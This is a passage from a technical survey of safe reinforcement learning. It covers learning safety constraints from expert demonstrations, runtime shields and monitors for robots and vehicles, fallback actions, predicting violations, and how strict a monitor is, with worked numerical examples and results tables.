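CoCoRL, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), does not require knowledge of the reward. It describes each demonstrated policy by the expected discounted totals of features such as time spent close to another vehicle. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features and that a policy is safe if the expected total of each cost stays below a limit.

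Under these assumptions, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. If two policies have costs J₁ and J₂, both at most ξ, then λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂ is also at most ξ for any λ between 0 and 1. CoCoRL therefore accepts every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrated totals, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The method requires the experts to be safe but not necessarily optimal.

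Suppose one operator spends 2 seconds per trip close to other vehicles and 10 seconds above walking pace, while another spends 6 seconds close to them and never exceeds walking pace. CoCoRL accepts a policy with totals of 4 and 5 seconds because it is halfway between the two. It rejects a policy with totals of 1 and 1, which looks more careful than the accepted one, because that policy is not a mixture of the two and the method has no information about which features are harmful. Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is unavoidable without further assumptions. For any policy that is not a mixture of the demonstrations, some combination of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe.

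Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes an agent replay what experts have done, so it cannot meaningfully generalise and may perform very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer part of this objection with driving experiments. They gave CoCoRL recordings of cars turning left and right at a simulated crossroads, then rewarded it for going straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned a high reward. An idealised imitation method, which could only choose among the demonstrated policies, did much worse. When the surrounding drivers became more aggressive, the imitation method also became unsafe, while CoCoRL stayed safe. CoCoRL's optimiser sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car then stood still before the crossroads and earned no reward.

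In simpler grid environments, however, CoCoRL did exactly as well as the imitation method, even when the goals were new. The agent gained nothing from mixing there, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' objection. How far CoCoRL generalises therefore depends on the features. Although no recorded car went straight on, doing so can resemble a mixture of left and right turns in speed and distance.

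### The expert's region as a formula

Baert and colleagues were inspired by CoCoRL but wanted a constraint that people can read. They use a one-class decision tree, which learns only from examples of acceptable behaviour. At each step, the tree finds the ranges of a feature in which the expert's data are concentrated, ending with a set of boxes that enclose the data. The method treats everything outside the boxes as a violation and writes this rule as a logical formula.

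In their introductory example, an agent travels from the lower left to the upper right of a square and has to avoid a forbidden area. The expert's paths run along the bottom and then up the right-hand side, so two boxes cover them. The first version of the formula has six clauses, most of which merely mark the edges of the recorded paths. After pruning, one clause remains:

x > 0.1 and x < 0.7 and y > 0.3.

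To decide which clauses to prune, Baert and colleagues train an agent under the full formula and count how often it breaks each one. They keep the clauses it breaks often, reasoning that an agent seeking reward will keep running into genuine constraints. Their method therefore uses reward at this stage, as Kim and colleagues' algorithm does. The proof for CoCoRL does not apply here, because the two boxes form an L, and a mixture of points from its two arms can lie outside both boxes.

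The learned formulas still depended heavily on the recorded task. Baert and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal. With rules learned from recordings of that task, its average reward was 13.9 and its safety cost was 27.9. With rules from a box-pushing task, the cost fell to 4.5, but the reward fell to 0.5. On the box-pushing task, rules from the goal task were too lenient and roughly doubled the cost, from 26.2 to 54.5, with no gain in reward. Both tasks had the same kind of hazard, so the rules must have captured something about how the experts moved as well as what they avoided.

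Readable rules at least let a person notice such mistakes. The tree learned sensible speed and following-distance limits from recordings of German motorway traffic. It also learned a rule that Baert and colleagues themselves call debatable, which pushes a car out of the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is nearly empty.

### Results with human demonstrations

Most of these experiments used trained programs as experts. In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) instead recorded people steering simulated robots with a keyboard. They collected 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments, and trained every method with three random seeds.

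The comparison covered four methods that learn from safe demonstrations, including SAC-GAIL, ICRL and VICRL. SAC-GAIL rewards the agent only for behaving like the demonstrator. ICRL, from 2021, estimates the probability φ that each action is safe in its state, and multiplies these probabilities over the whole episode. A single unfamiliar step can therefore make the entire episode count as unsafe, and even 100 steps that are each 99 per cent likely to be safe give a product of only 0.37. VICRL, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learns a distribution over possible constraints instead of a single estimate.

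Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones instead of inferring a constraint. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and caps the estimated value of every action at that of a similar demonstrated step. An agent that has strayed from the demonstrated states can therefore still learn to value actions that lead back to them.

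The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode. SAC is a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety.

| Method | PointGoal1 reward / cost | PointCircle2 reward / cost | CarButton1 reward / cost | CarPush2 reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 27.47 / 49.15 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 1.50 / 245.36 |
| ICRL, setting 2 | 23.21 / 62.60 | 28.36 / 177.88 | 0.31 / 222.01 | 0.00 / 203.10 |
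| ICRL, setting 7 | −0.50 / 42.80 | 8.21 / 34.07 | −15.83 / 145.94 | 1.15 / 178.81 |
| VICRL | 21.87 / 62.97 | 26.29 / 5.49 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −9.05 / 55.80 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 44.80 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 0.14 / 98.15 | 0.76 / 87.97 |
| SafeQIL | 5.27 / 34.22 | 27.06 / 29.28 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −0.62 / 57.20 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.39 / 0.00 | 24.28 / 0.00 | 14.11 / 0.00 | 7.46 / 0.00 |

On PointGoal1, where a robot must reach goals among several obstacles, VICRL and the first version of ICRL had higher costs than SAC. Part of the difference may come from PPO, another standard learner, on which both methods build. Without any constraint, PPO had costs of 60.99 and 57.17 in the two settings, so the learned constraints seem to have had little effect. The second version of ICRL had a lower average cost, but it earned no reward and its results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation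 of 35.43. The methods may have performed poorly because people steering by keyboard miss out on reward for many reasons besides safety, such as slow reactions, and the methods cannot distinguish these from caution.

In PointCircle2, where the only constraint is a boundary, VICRL cut the cost from 392.20 to 5.49 and earned slightly more reward than the human. On CarButton1, which requires more interaction with objects, it reduced the cost to 34.65 but ended with a reward of −14.12. The human scored 14.11 on the same task with zero cost, so acting safely did not require such a low reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute VICRL's low reward to constraints that restrict the policy too much. SafeQIL lowered the reward less but had twice the cost, with a standard deviation of 72.96 over three seeds. No method matched the human's zero cost on any of the four tasks.

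### From training constraint to runtime check

All of these methods use the learned constraint to train a policy. They are not runtime monitors, because nothing outside the policy checks its actions after training. A learned constraint could be the basis for a monitor, and Baert and colleagues' formula would be easy to evaluate at every step. But a monitor's constraint must also cover unsafe actions that bring no extra reward, which a well-trained agent would have no reason to take.

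Driving the cart down the stairs earns nothing, so the operator passed up no reward by avoiding it. Kim and colleagues' algorithm is unlikely to forbid the stairs as long as its policies stay away from them, and Baert and colleagues' pruning would probably delete a clause that forbids them. The missing rule is harmless for an agent that pursues reward competently, but a monitor also has to stop an untrained or faulty agent, which may well drive down the stairs. Forbidding every action the expert did not take would protect such an agent, but it would also forbid the outer loop.

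Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, built a runtime filter this way. They replace the reward with a reference controller that completes the task but ignores safety, and they assume a known model of the system's dynamics. A variant of Kim and colleagues' algorithm compares the controller with the expert and learns which states the expert avoided. It then labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and they use these labels to train a filter that changes the controller's commands as little as possible.

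Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of this algorithm identifies every state from which an accident is already unavoidable, provided that the expert is suitably random or the recordings cover several tasks. A shield has to keep the agent out of these states. Which states these are depends on how quickly the vehicle can brake or turn, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another.

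In practice, Yang and Sibai's filter also marked regions far from the recordings as unsafe, because the expert had never been there. This did limited harm in a simple navigation task, where the robot never collided and reached its goal in 80.6 per cent of trials. With the barrier function method of Lindemann and colleagues, which treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, the robot also never collided but reached its goal in only 9.8 per cent of trials. A simulated quadrotor crashed in 17.1 per cent of trials with Yang and Sibai's filter, compared with 1.5 per cent with a filter trained on the true labels. A slower version of their training procedure reduced the crash rate to 9.3 per cent.

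## What the monitor does when an action breaks a rule

The designer of a monitor has to choose both the rules and how the monitor responds when the agent proposes an action that breaks one. Suppose the delivery cart is approaching an obstacle and a rule forbids going straight. The cart's policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to going straight, 0.2 to steering around the obstacle, 0.1 to braking, 0.06 to keeping left and 0.04 to swerving.

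### Alarm, veto, replacement and restriction

Suppose a cart's policy chooses an action that would drive it into an obstacle. A monitor that only raises an alarm lets the cart drive on, so it prevents a collision only if a person or another system reacts in time. A monitor with a veto rejects the action and requests another. It can sample from the policy again until it gets a permitted action. Alternatively, as Alshiekh and colleagues propose, the agent can rank its actions and the monitor can take the highest-ranked safe one, which here is steering around the obstacle. A third kind of monitor substitutes an action of its own, such as braking, even if the policy ranked it low.

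Restriction takes place before the policy chooses. The monitor removes the forbidden actions and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write this as

π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z,

where S(s, a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the total probability the policy gave to permitted actions. In the example Z is 0.4, so the probability of steering around the obstacle rises to 0.5 and that of braking to 0.25. Drawing again until a permitted action comes up produces exactly the same probabilities.

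The choice between veto, replacement and restriction matters only if the rule allows more than one action. If braking is the only action allowed near an obstacle, all three make the cart brake. Müller and colleagues use rules of this kind, which allow only one action.

Könighofer and colleagues call a check before the agent chooses an action pre-shielding and a check afterward post-shielding. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must be able to take a list of forbidden actions as input. Post-shielding is usually easier to add because it only has to overwrite unsafe actions. It even works with a fully trained agent that has no information about the shield.

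A monitor cannot list every possible braking force, so for continuous actions it usually adjusts the command. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a safety layer that computes the smallest change that keeps the predicted next state within its limits. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the agent's command with that of a safe controller:

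executed action = (1 − λ) · agent's action + λ · safe action.

The weight λ on the safe controller's command rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows, which avoids an abrupt switch at the last moment. If the agent's command is to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the safe controller's is to brake at 2 m/s², a λ of 0.25 makes the cart accelerate at 0.25 m/s². A blend always stays within the range of commands the machine can execute, but it can still be unsafe. If the agent steers right around a pillar and the safe controller steers left, an equal blend sends the cart straight into it.

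### The safety layer in the Karlsruhe study

Müller and colleagues call their monitor a safety layer. It checks each action after the agent has chosen it, going through the rules in order:

1. If the state does not meet all of a rule's conditions, the monitor moves on to the next rule.
2. If the state meets them and the agent's action is the one the rule prescribes, the monitor stops searching and passes the action on.
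3. If the state meets them and the agent's action differs, the monitor substitutes the rule's action and stops searching.
4. If no rule applies, the agent's action passes unchanged.

For continuous actions, the monitor first converts the command into one of the intervals that the rules use. The published algorithm does not specify which value within the interval the monitor should send when it changes a command. A rule's conditions must hold exactly.

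Because the first matching rule decides, the order of the list matters when rules overlap. Rules from a single decision tree never overlap, but adding a rule by hand or merging the rules of two experts can create overlaps. For example, the warehouse manager might restore the rule for swerving when a pedestrian steps out, which the filter had dropped for low support. If a pedestrian steps out in the marked corridor, the rule for keeping left also applies. The cart swerves only if the pedestrian rule comes before the rule for keeping left in the list. Otherwise, the monitor makes the cart keep left.

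The safety layer gives no protection in states without a rule. The cart's two learned rules covered 480 of the 1,000 logged states. In the other 520, the cart would do whatever its policy chose, including driving into a shelf at full speed.

The monitor also ignores how dangerous a deviation is. It only tests whether the agent's action matches the rule's, so near an obstacle it replaces a safe steering manoeuvre just as it replaces driving straight ahead. AIhub describes a shield that distinguishes between degrees of risk. One of its rules gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the agent accelerates with an obstacle in front, and two others give 0.4 for turning towards an obstacle at the side. The shield multiplies each figure by the probability, based on sensor readings, that the obstacle is there. If that probability is 0.8 in front, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right, the risk of a crash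 is 0.72 for accelerating, 0.08 for turning left and 0.20 for turning right. But someone has to supply the crash probabilities, because a log of safe driving doesn't contain them.

### Why checking one step at a time can fail

Suppose the braking rule applies when an obstacle is less than 2 metres away, and the cart can brake at 2 m/s². The operator always approached obstacles at 2 m/s. A cart moving at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At the operator's speed this is 1 metre, so the rule was adequate. The tree did not include speed because the operator's speed near obstacles never varied.

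Now a learning agent drives the cart towards the obstacle at 4 m/s and needs 4 metres to stop. At a distance of 3 metres a collision is already unavoidable, but no rule applies, so the monitor passes the agent's command. The monitor enforces its rule correctly throughout, but it only starts braking at 2 metres, and the cart hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s.

Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the agent can no longer rule out harm, even though none has yet occurred. Shperberg, Liu and Stone illustrate the problem with a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. Forbidding the final action doesn't prevent the disaster, because any alternative also leads to it, and the agent's mistake was the earlier action that led into the chain.

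The remedy is to permit an action only if a safe continuation will still be available afterwards. For the cart, this means that the distance remaining after the action must exceed the stopping distance at the new speed. A shield computed from a specification applies the same principle when it keeps the agent inside the winning region. For a car following another, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Rule-Based Shield*, use a minimum distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules by the company Mobileye:

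d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 second, and a, b_r and b_f at 2, 5 and 8 m/s², the rear car must stay at least 44.4 metres behind. The formula is a small model of how cars move, and Müller and colleagues wanted to avoid using one.

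Other methods estimate whether a safe continuation exists. Goodall and Belardinelli train a backup policy to be as safe as possible. The main policy may act only while the backup could still keep the risk of a violation within the limit for that step. If the limits for all steps add up to at most ε, and the agent starts in a state where the backup meets the overall limit, the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. When the method has to learn its risk estimates, it may allow unsafe actions early in training.

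*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that intervenes if an action would prove unsafe within the next N steps. It then simulates possible continuations and takes the action that scores best. The designer has to make N large enough for the agent to avoid the danger. The cart needs 2 seconds to stop from 4 m/s, which is four steps at two decisions a second, so a lookahead of three steps would be too short.

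### When the monitor permits no action

The Karlsruhe monitor always has an action to send, because each of its rules prescribes one. Rules that only forbid actions can together forbid every available action. For example, one rule may forbid going straight because of an obstacle, others turning because of shelves on both sides, and another braking because a forklift is close behind.

A shield that keeps the agent inside the winning region always leaves it at least one permitted action. But if the real environment differs from the model, the agent can end up outside that region. Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise defining a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available. When every action is unsafe, the rule-based shield of Shperberg and colleagues picks one at random. They suggest ranking the possible outcomes by severity, for example by the risk of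 injury, as future work.

A fallback action is safe only if it is available whenever the monitor may need it and leads to a state in which the agent can remain safe. Braking meets this test when the cart is moving at 4 m/s and is 5 metres from the obstacle, but not when it is 3 metres away. Stopping can also cause harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that starts boiling water and then leaves the kitchen to help with the groceries. The robot must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Halting it on the porch would guarantee a violation, whereas sending it back to the kitchen or switching off the stove remotely would prevent one.

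In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) give the robot an ordered list of fallbacks. The robot first tries to stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every state in its operating range. If that fails, it reverses to the last state in which it had a permitted action, then searches a larger set of plans, and finally asks a person to take over. The advance check of the braking manoeuvre assumes an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, so an unexpected load or a blind spot can invalidate it. Zhong and colleagues also want developers to report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate, because a robot can have a low collision rate simply by stopping constantly.

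### Predicting how an episode will end

A monitor can estimate the probability that an episode, meaning one run of the task, will end in a safety violation, rather than check single actions. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) does this at each step and needs only the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the return from each action in the current state.

SMARLA first groups states to which the agent assigns similar Q-values. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width d, rounds up, and puts two states in the same group if the results match for every action. With d = 5, values of −41 and −44 both become −8. In CartPole this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups. The monitor then records which groups the agent has visited so far in the episode, ignoring their order. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this record to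 estimate the probability of a violation. It is trained on earlier episodes, labelled unsafe if a violation occurred and safe otherwise. The training data contained 2,200 episodes each for CartPole and Mountain Car and 4,000 for a simulated motorway, with 215 to 279 unsafe episodes in each set.

Because the trees' predictions differ, the monitor also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval around the probability. It can raise an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50 per cent, or wait until the lower end does. Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer the upper end because it gives earlier warnings. They tested the monitor on 1,000 episodes per environment.

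| Environment | Violations predicted (upper end) | False alarms, upper / lower end | Average steps left before the violation, upper / lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99 of 99 | 11 / 0 | 104.5 / 83.4 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 / 1 | 74.2 / 50.8 |
| Motorway | 40 of 59 | 46 / 38 | 3.1 / 3.0 |

The motorway is the most realistic of the three environments and gave the weakest results. The monitor missed 19 of the 59 collisions, raised nearly as many false alarms as there were collisions, and sometimes gave only one step of warning. Zolfagharian and colleagues let each episode continue after the alarm to check the prediction, so their results measure the time available for a response but not whether a response would have prevented the violation.

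A prediction of this kind can reflect dangers that build up over many steps, which the Karlsruhe rules miss. But it doesn't identify a safe action, so the designer still needs a fallback. It also requires examples of failure, which recordings of a safe expert don't contain. When the agent enters a group of states that was absent from the training data, the monitor can stop the agent or ignore that group. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored such groups because they were rare in the tests.

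Wang and colleagues developed the idea further with a model that people can inspect. They describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and count how often one situation followed another in recorded runs. From these counts, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will remain safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In driving simulations, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that produced no false alarms.

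Wang and colleagues also tested responses to the warnings in household agents. When the monitor prompted the agent to reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37 per cent and task completion fell to 80.4 per cent of its original level. A stricter setting that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but reduced task completion further.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies similar models to AI agents and lets the designer choose whether the monitor blocks an action, warns the agent, waits for human approval or suggests a safer alternative. Looking up the risk takes less than a microsecond, but in about 15 per cent of steps a language model has to classify the action first.

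### Rules written after an accident

Shperberg, Liu and Stone used a shield that derived its rules from failures. It stored every state-action pair that had caused a catastrophe and forbade the agent to repeat it. This works only if the same states recur, which they almost never do in a continuous environment.

In the later rule-based shield, training paused whenever a simulated car crashed, and an expert, one of the paper's co-authors, received a video and a record of the events. The expert identified the mistake, which could have occurred many steps before the crash, and wrote rules that forbade it and similar mistakes. Training resumed with these rules added to the list.

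Across six driving scenarios and five training runs, the expert needed 28 rules in total, most of them within the first 40,000 steps of a run. The collision rate quickly fell to almost zero. Ten agents sharing one list made almost ten times fewer mistakes in total than ten agents with separate lists.

This method needs only one accident to create a rule, whereas the Karlsruhe filter requires more than 75 recorded cases. The rules also forbid only the actions that the expert considers dangerous. But an accident has to happen first, and someone has to diagnose it correctly. Shperberg and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete set of driving rules in advance. In one of their simulations, two other cars collided at a junction, and the collision pushed one of them into the agent's path. The RSS rules did not cover this situation.

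More recent methods update a shield from the agent's experience, without an expert to diagnose each failure. Brorholt and colleagues re-estimate the transition probabilities and recompute their shield after every 1,000 episodes. The shield looks 100 steps ahead by default. But the estimates need a margin for error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found in experiments that a shield based on a single best estimate of each probability can violate its safety requirement.

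## How strict a monitor is and what sets its strictness

Strictness is how much of the agent's choice a monitor removes. Its two components are coverage, the share of states in which at least one rule applies, and narrowness, how little the monitor permits in those states.

### Coverage and narrowness

The delivery cart's two learned rules apply in 480 of the 1,000 logged states and leave one of its five actions there. A monitor with the single rule "never swerve" applies in all 1,000 states but leaves four of the five actions. It has about twice the coverage and is much less narrow. One way to combine the two components is to average the share of forbidden actions over all states:

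average of 1 − |∇(s)| / |A|,

where |∇(s)| is the number of actions the monitor allows in state s and |A| is the number of all actions. The learned rules score 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384, and the ban on swerving scores 0.2. This average counts all actions as equally important. In practice, forbidding the one action that gets the cart to its destination costs more than forbidding three useless ones.

Heck and colleagues avoid such weighting by comparing the policies that each shield leaves unchanged. One shield is at least as permissive as another only if it allows every policy the other allows. By this standard, neither of the cart's monitors is stricter, because each can allow a policy that the other does not. The learned rules can allow a policy that swerves on the open floor, and the ban can allow one that drives straight down the marked corridor.

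Coverage also depends on whose states are counted. The 48 per cent figure is for the states in the operator's log, whereas an agent that spent the whole day on open floor would never enter a state that a rule covers.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) varied only the shield's coverage in a simulated warehouse with several fork-lift trucks. The shield restricted one truck at certain crossings and left it free elsewhere. They started with the crossings nearest the exit, where every truck has to deliver its packages and the aisles are most crowded. Without a shield, the truck's average score during training was −186 and it completed 16 per cent of its episodes. With two shielded crossings, it averaged −27.6 and completed 31 per cent, and with eight, it averaged 420 and completed 71 per cent. Shielding more than eight crossings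 made very little difference, presumably because collisions were rarer at the additional ones.

### Why a stricter filter makes a looser monitor

In the Karlsruhe method, raising the minimum support or the minimum confidence makes the monitor less strict or leaves its strictness unchanged. A higher threshold can only disqualify nodes of the decision tree, so coverage falls or stays the same. Narrowness doesn't change, because every rule still prescribes a single action.

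The number of rules can rise or fall. The table shows the results of applying four minimum confidences to the cart's log, with the minimum support fixed at 0.005.

| Minimum confidence | Rules | States covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Always keep left | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | Keep left in the corridor; brake near an obstacle | 480 |
| 0.978 | Keep left in the corridor | 400 |
| 0.99 | None | 0 |

At 0.60 the algorithm stops at the root of the tree because the operator kept left in 609 of the 1,000 states. The monitor then has one rule, which covers every state and makes the cart keep left even when an obstacle is in front of it.

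Müller and colleagues varied the minimum support and minimum confidence on their CartPole recordings. They got the most rules with a minimum support of 0 and a minimum confidence of 1, which they call the unfiltered set. (Their published algorithm requires a node's confidence to exceed the minimum, which is impossible at 1, so they presumably also accepted nodes that equalled it.) With the minimum support still at 0, the number of rules fell steadily as they lowered the minimum confidence. This contradicts their conclusion that requiring higher confidence yields fewer rules.

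Lowering the minimum confidence can either reduce or increase the number of rules, depending on the minimum support. If the minimum support is 0, every path yields a rule, because every path reaches a leaf that contains a single action. A lower minimum confidence then lets the algorithm stop earlier, so one short rule replaces several long ones. If the minimum support is above 0, a high minimum confidence can push the search down to nodes that contain too few states, and the path then yields no rule.

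The same mechanism explains the length of the rules. The unfiltered set also had the longest rules on average. For minimum supports above 0, the longest rules appeared near the middle of the confidence scale. There the algorithm has to apply several tests before a node qualifies, but the nodes it reaches are still large enough to meet the minimum support.

A shorter list of rules is easier to read but can be just as strict. With a minimum support of 0, the monitor prescribes an action in every state, however low the minimum confidence is. At the lowest settings, only one rule would remain, and it would require the CartPole agent to push the cart in the same direction at every step.

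### A monitor that prescribes everywhere

The unfiltered set prescribes an action in every state. If r(s) is the prescribed action, the monitored policy is

π_∇(s) = r(s) for every state s,

whatever the agent's own policy π would have done. The agent can go on learning, but nothing it learns changes the actions that reach the environment. An untrained agent and an excellent one behave identically. The monitor has become the policy, and that policy is a decision tree trained to copy the expert, which is behaviour cloning under another name. When Müller and colleagues let an untrained agent play under the unfiltered set, they were therefore measuring how well the tree itself plays.

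The tree's questions divide the whole range of possible states, so the rules cover every state, and each rule extends to situations the expert never demonstrated. The cart's braking rule, for example, also applies at speeds the operator never drove.

A monitor of this kind would also overrule a competent agent. Müller and colleagues trained an agent on CartPole and repeatedly checked how often its choices agreed with the rules. Agreement approached 95 per cent for the filtered set but not for the unfiltered set. They suggest that two independently trained policies are unlikely to choose the same action in every state, even if both solve the task. If the monitor had been on, it would have intervened each time the agent's choice differed from the rules.

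### A person writes the rule and a solver fits the numbers

A monitor that prescribes every action does no harm if its prescriptions are right. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) builds such a shield for a small puzzle, Tiger. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can open a door, or listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1. Listening gives the wrong answer 15 per cent of the time.

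The agent cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It chooses actions by partially observable Monte-Carlo planning (POMCP), which simulates many possible continuations and takes the action with the best average return. POMCP works out each decision as it comes up and never stores a complete policy that a person could inspect.

Mazzi and colleagues ask a person to write the form of the rules and leave the numbers blank. Their template for Tiger is:

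- listen when p_right ≤ x₁ and p_left ≤ x₂;
- open the right door when p_right ≥ x₃;
- open the left door when p_left ≥ x₄;
- where x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₃ > 0.9.

Here p_right is the agent's probability that the treasure is behind the right door. Every solution must meet the hard requirements in the last line, which make the rules treat both doors alike and require the agent to be more than 90 per cent sure before it opens one.

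The numbers come from recorded runs. For each recorded step and each rule, the method writes a clause that requires the rule's condition to be true if the planner took the rule's action and false otherwise. The planner makes mistakes and the template simplifies its behaviour, so usually no set of numbers satisfies every clause. The solver may therefore ignore clauses, with a penalty of 1 for each. It looks for numbers that meet all the hard requirements while ignoring as few clauses as possible, which makes this a maximum satisfiability problem (MAX-SMT). If several solutions are equally good, the solver picks the one closest to the recorded beliefs.

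*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives an example in which the agent should listen while the probability of treasure behind either door is at most 0.847 and open a door once its probability reaches 0.966. Bayes' rule explains these numbers. Hearing the tiger once behind the left door raises the probability of treasure on the right from 0.5 to 0.85, and hearing it there again raises it to 0.97. Apart from small errors in the planner's estimates, the belief never falls between these two values, so any opening threshold in the gap would produce the same behaviour. Opening at 0.85 would give an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, compared with about 6.7 at 0.97.

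The shield also allows small departures from the rules. If a rule permits high speed when the risk of collision is below 5 per cent, Mazzi and colleagues want the shield to block high speed at 40 per cent but perhaps not at 5.2 per cent. They generate 1,000 beliefs that satisfy the rules and measure how far the agent's current belief is from the nearest one. Their measure is the Hellinger distance,

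H(P, Q) = √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2,

which is 0 for identical beliefs and at most 1. The shield permits an action if the distance is below 0.10, or if no rule restricts that action. If it permits no action at all, the agent takes a fallback action, which in Tiger is listening.

This tolerance also controls strictness. With the numbers above, a tolerance of 0.10 lowers the opening threshold from 0.966 to about 0.90, which has no effect because no belief falls in that range. A tolerance slightly above 0.15 would let the agent open a door at 0.85, after hearing the tiger only once, despite the hard minimum of 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.10, the shield allows exactly one action at every belief the agent normally reaches. The agent must listen at 0.85 or below and open a door at 0.97 or above.

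To test the shield, Mazzi and colleagues deliberately set the planner's reward range incorrectly. This range should equal the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, which is 110 in Tiger. If it is too low, the planner sometimes stops exploring before it finds the best action. For each value tested, they recorded the planner, fitted a shield to the recordings and ran the same planner with the shield. They used 1,000 runs for Tiger and 100 for a second task, velocity regulation.

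| Task | Reward range | Return without shield | Return with shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.702 | 3.702 | 0 |
| Tiger | 80 | 3.593 | 3.702 | 4 |
| Tiger | 60 | 3.088 | 3.702 | 121 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.173 | 3.702 | 647 |
| Velocity regulation | 103 (correct) | 24.716 | 26.045 | 7 |
| Velocity regulation | 90 | 18.030 | 22.680 | 12 |
| Velocity regulation | 70 | 4.943 | 8.970 | 51 |
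| Velocity regulation | 50 | 0.692 | 1.638 | 171 |

In Tiger, the shield always restored the return to the correct policy's level, even though the recordings contained the planner's mistakes. In the companion paper by Mazzi and colleagues, a planner with the reward range set to 40 chose wrongly in about 24 per cent of steps. The solver could ignore these steps because most of the others were correct, and the hard minimum excluded any rule that opened doors too early. Every shield included that minimum, so the experiment doesn't show how well the solver would have done without it.

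The Tiger shield never intervened when the reward range was correct. Although the shield left the agent no choice, the planner already did what it prescribed. The number of interventions therefore depends on the agent as well as the monitor, so it does not measure strictness.

In velocity regulation, a robot travels along a path of eight segments, each of which may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. It chooses among three speeds. Faster travel earns more reward but makes a collision, which costs 100, more likely. The shield restricts only the top speed. In the companion paper's example, the robot may use it if one of three conditions holds:

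- the probability that the segment is clear is at least 0.910;
- the probability that it is heavily obstructed is at most 0.013;
- the probability that it is clear is at least 0.838 and the probability that it is lightly obstructed is at least 0.132.

The hard minimum of 0.9 applies only to the first condition, so the third still permits top speed when the robot's belief that the way is clear is below 90 per cent. The rule and the planner differed in 33 of 3,500 decisions. In 29 of these, the belief was within the tolerance of 0.10. In the worst of the other four, the planner chose top speed although it assigned about equal probability to all three levels of obstruction.

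With the correct reward range, Mazzi and colleagues' shield intervened only 7 times in 3,500 steps but raised the return by 5.38 per cent. It blocked rare decisions in which the planner had run too few simulations to detect the risk. With the range set to 50, the shield intervened 171 times, but the improvement was not statistically significant. At that setting, the planner also made many mistakes at low and medium speeds, such as crawling along a clear path, and the shield had no rules for those speeds.

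Whereas Müller and colleagues recorded a separate expert, Mazzi and colleagues recorded the same planner that the shield later monitors. Their fitted rules therefore describe what the planner usually does, within limits set by a person. Such a shield can correct occasional lapses, but it can correct a consistent mistake only if the person's template or hard requirements rule it out.

### Thresholds on the chance of harm

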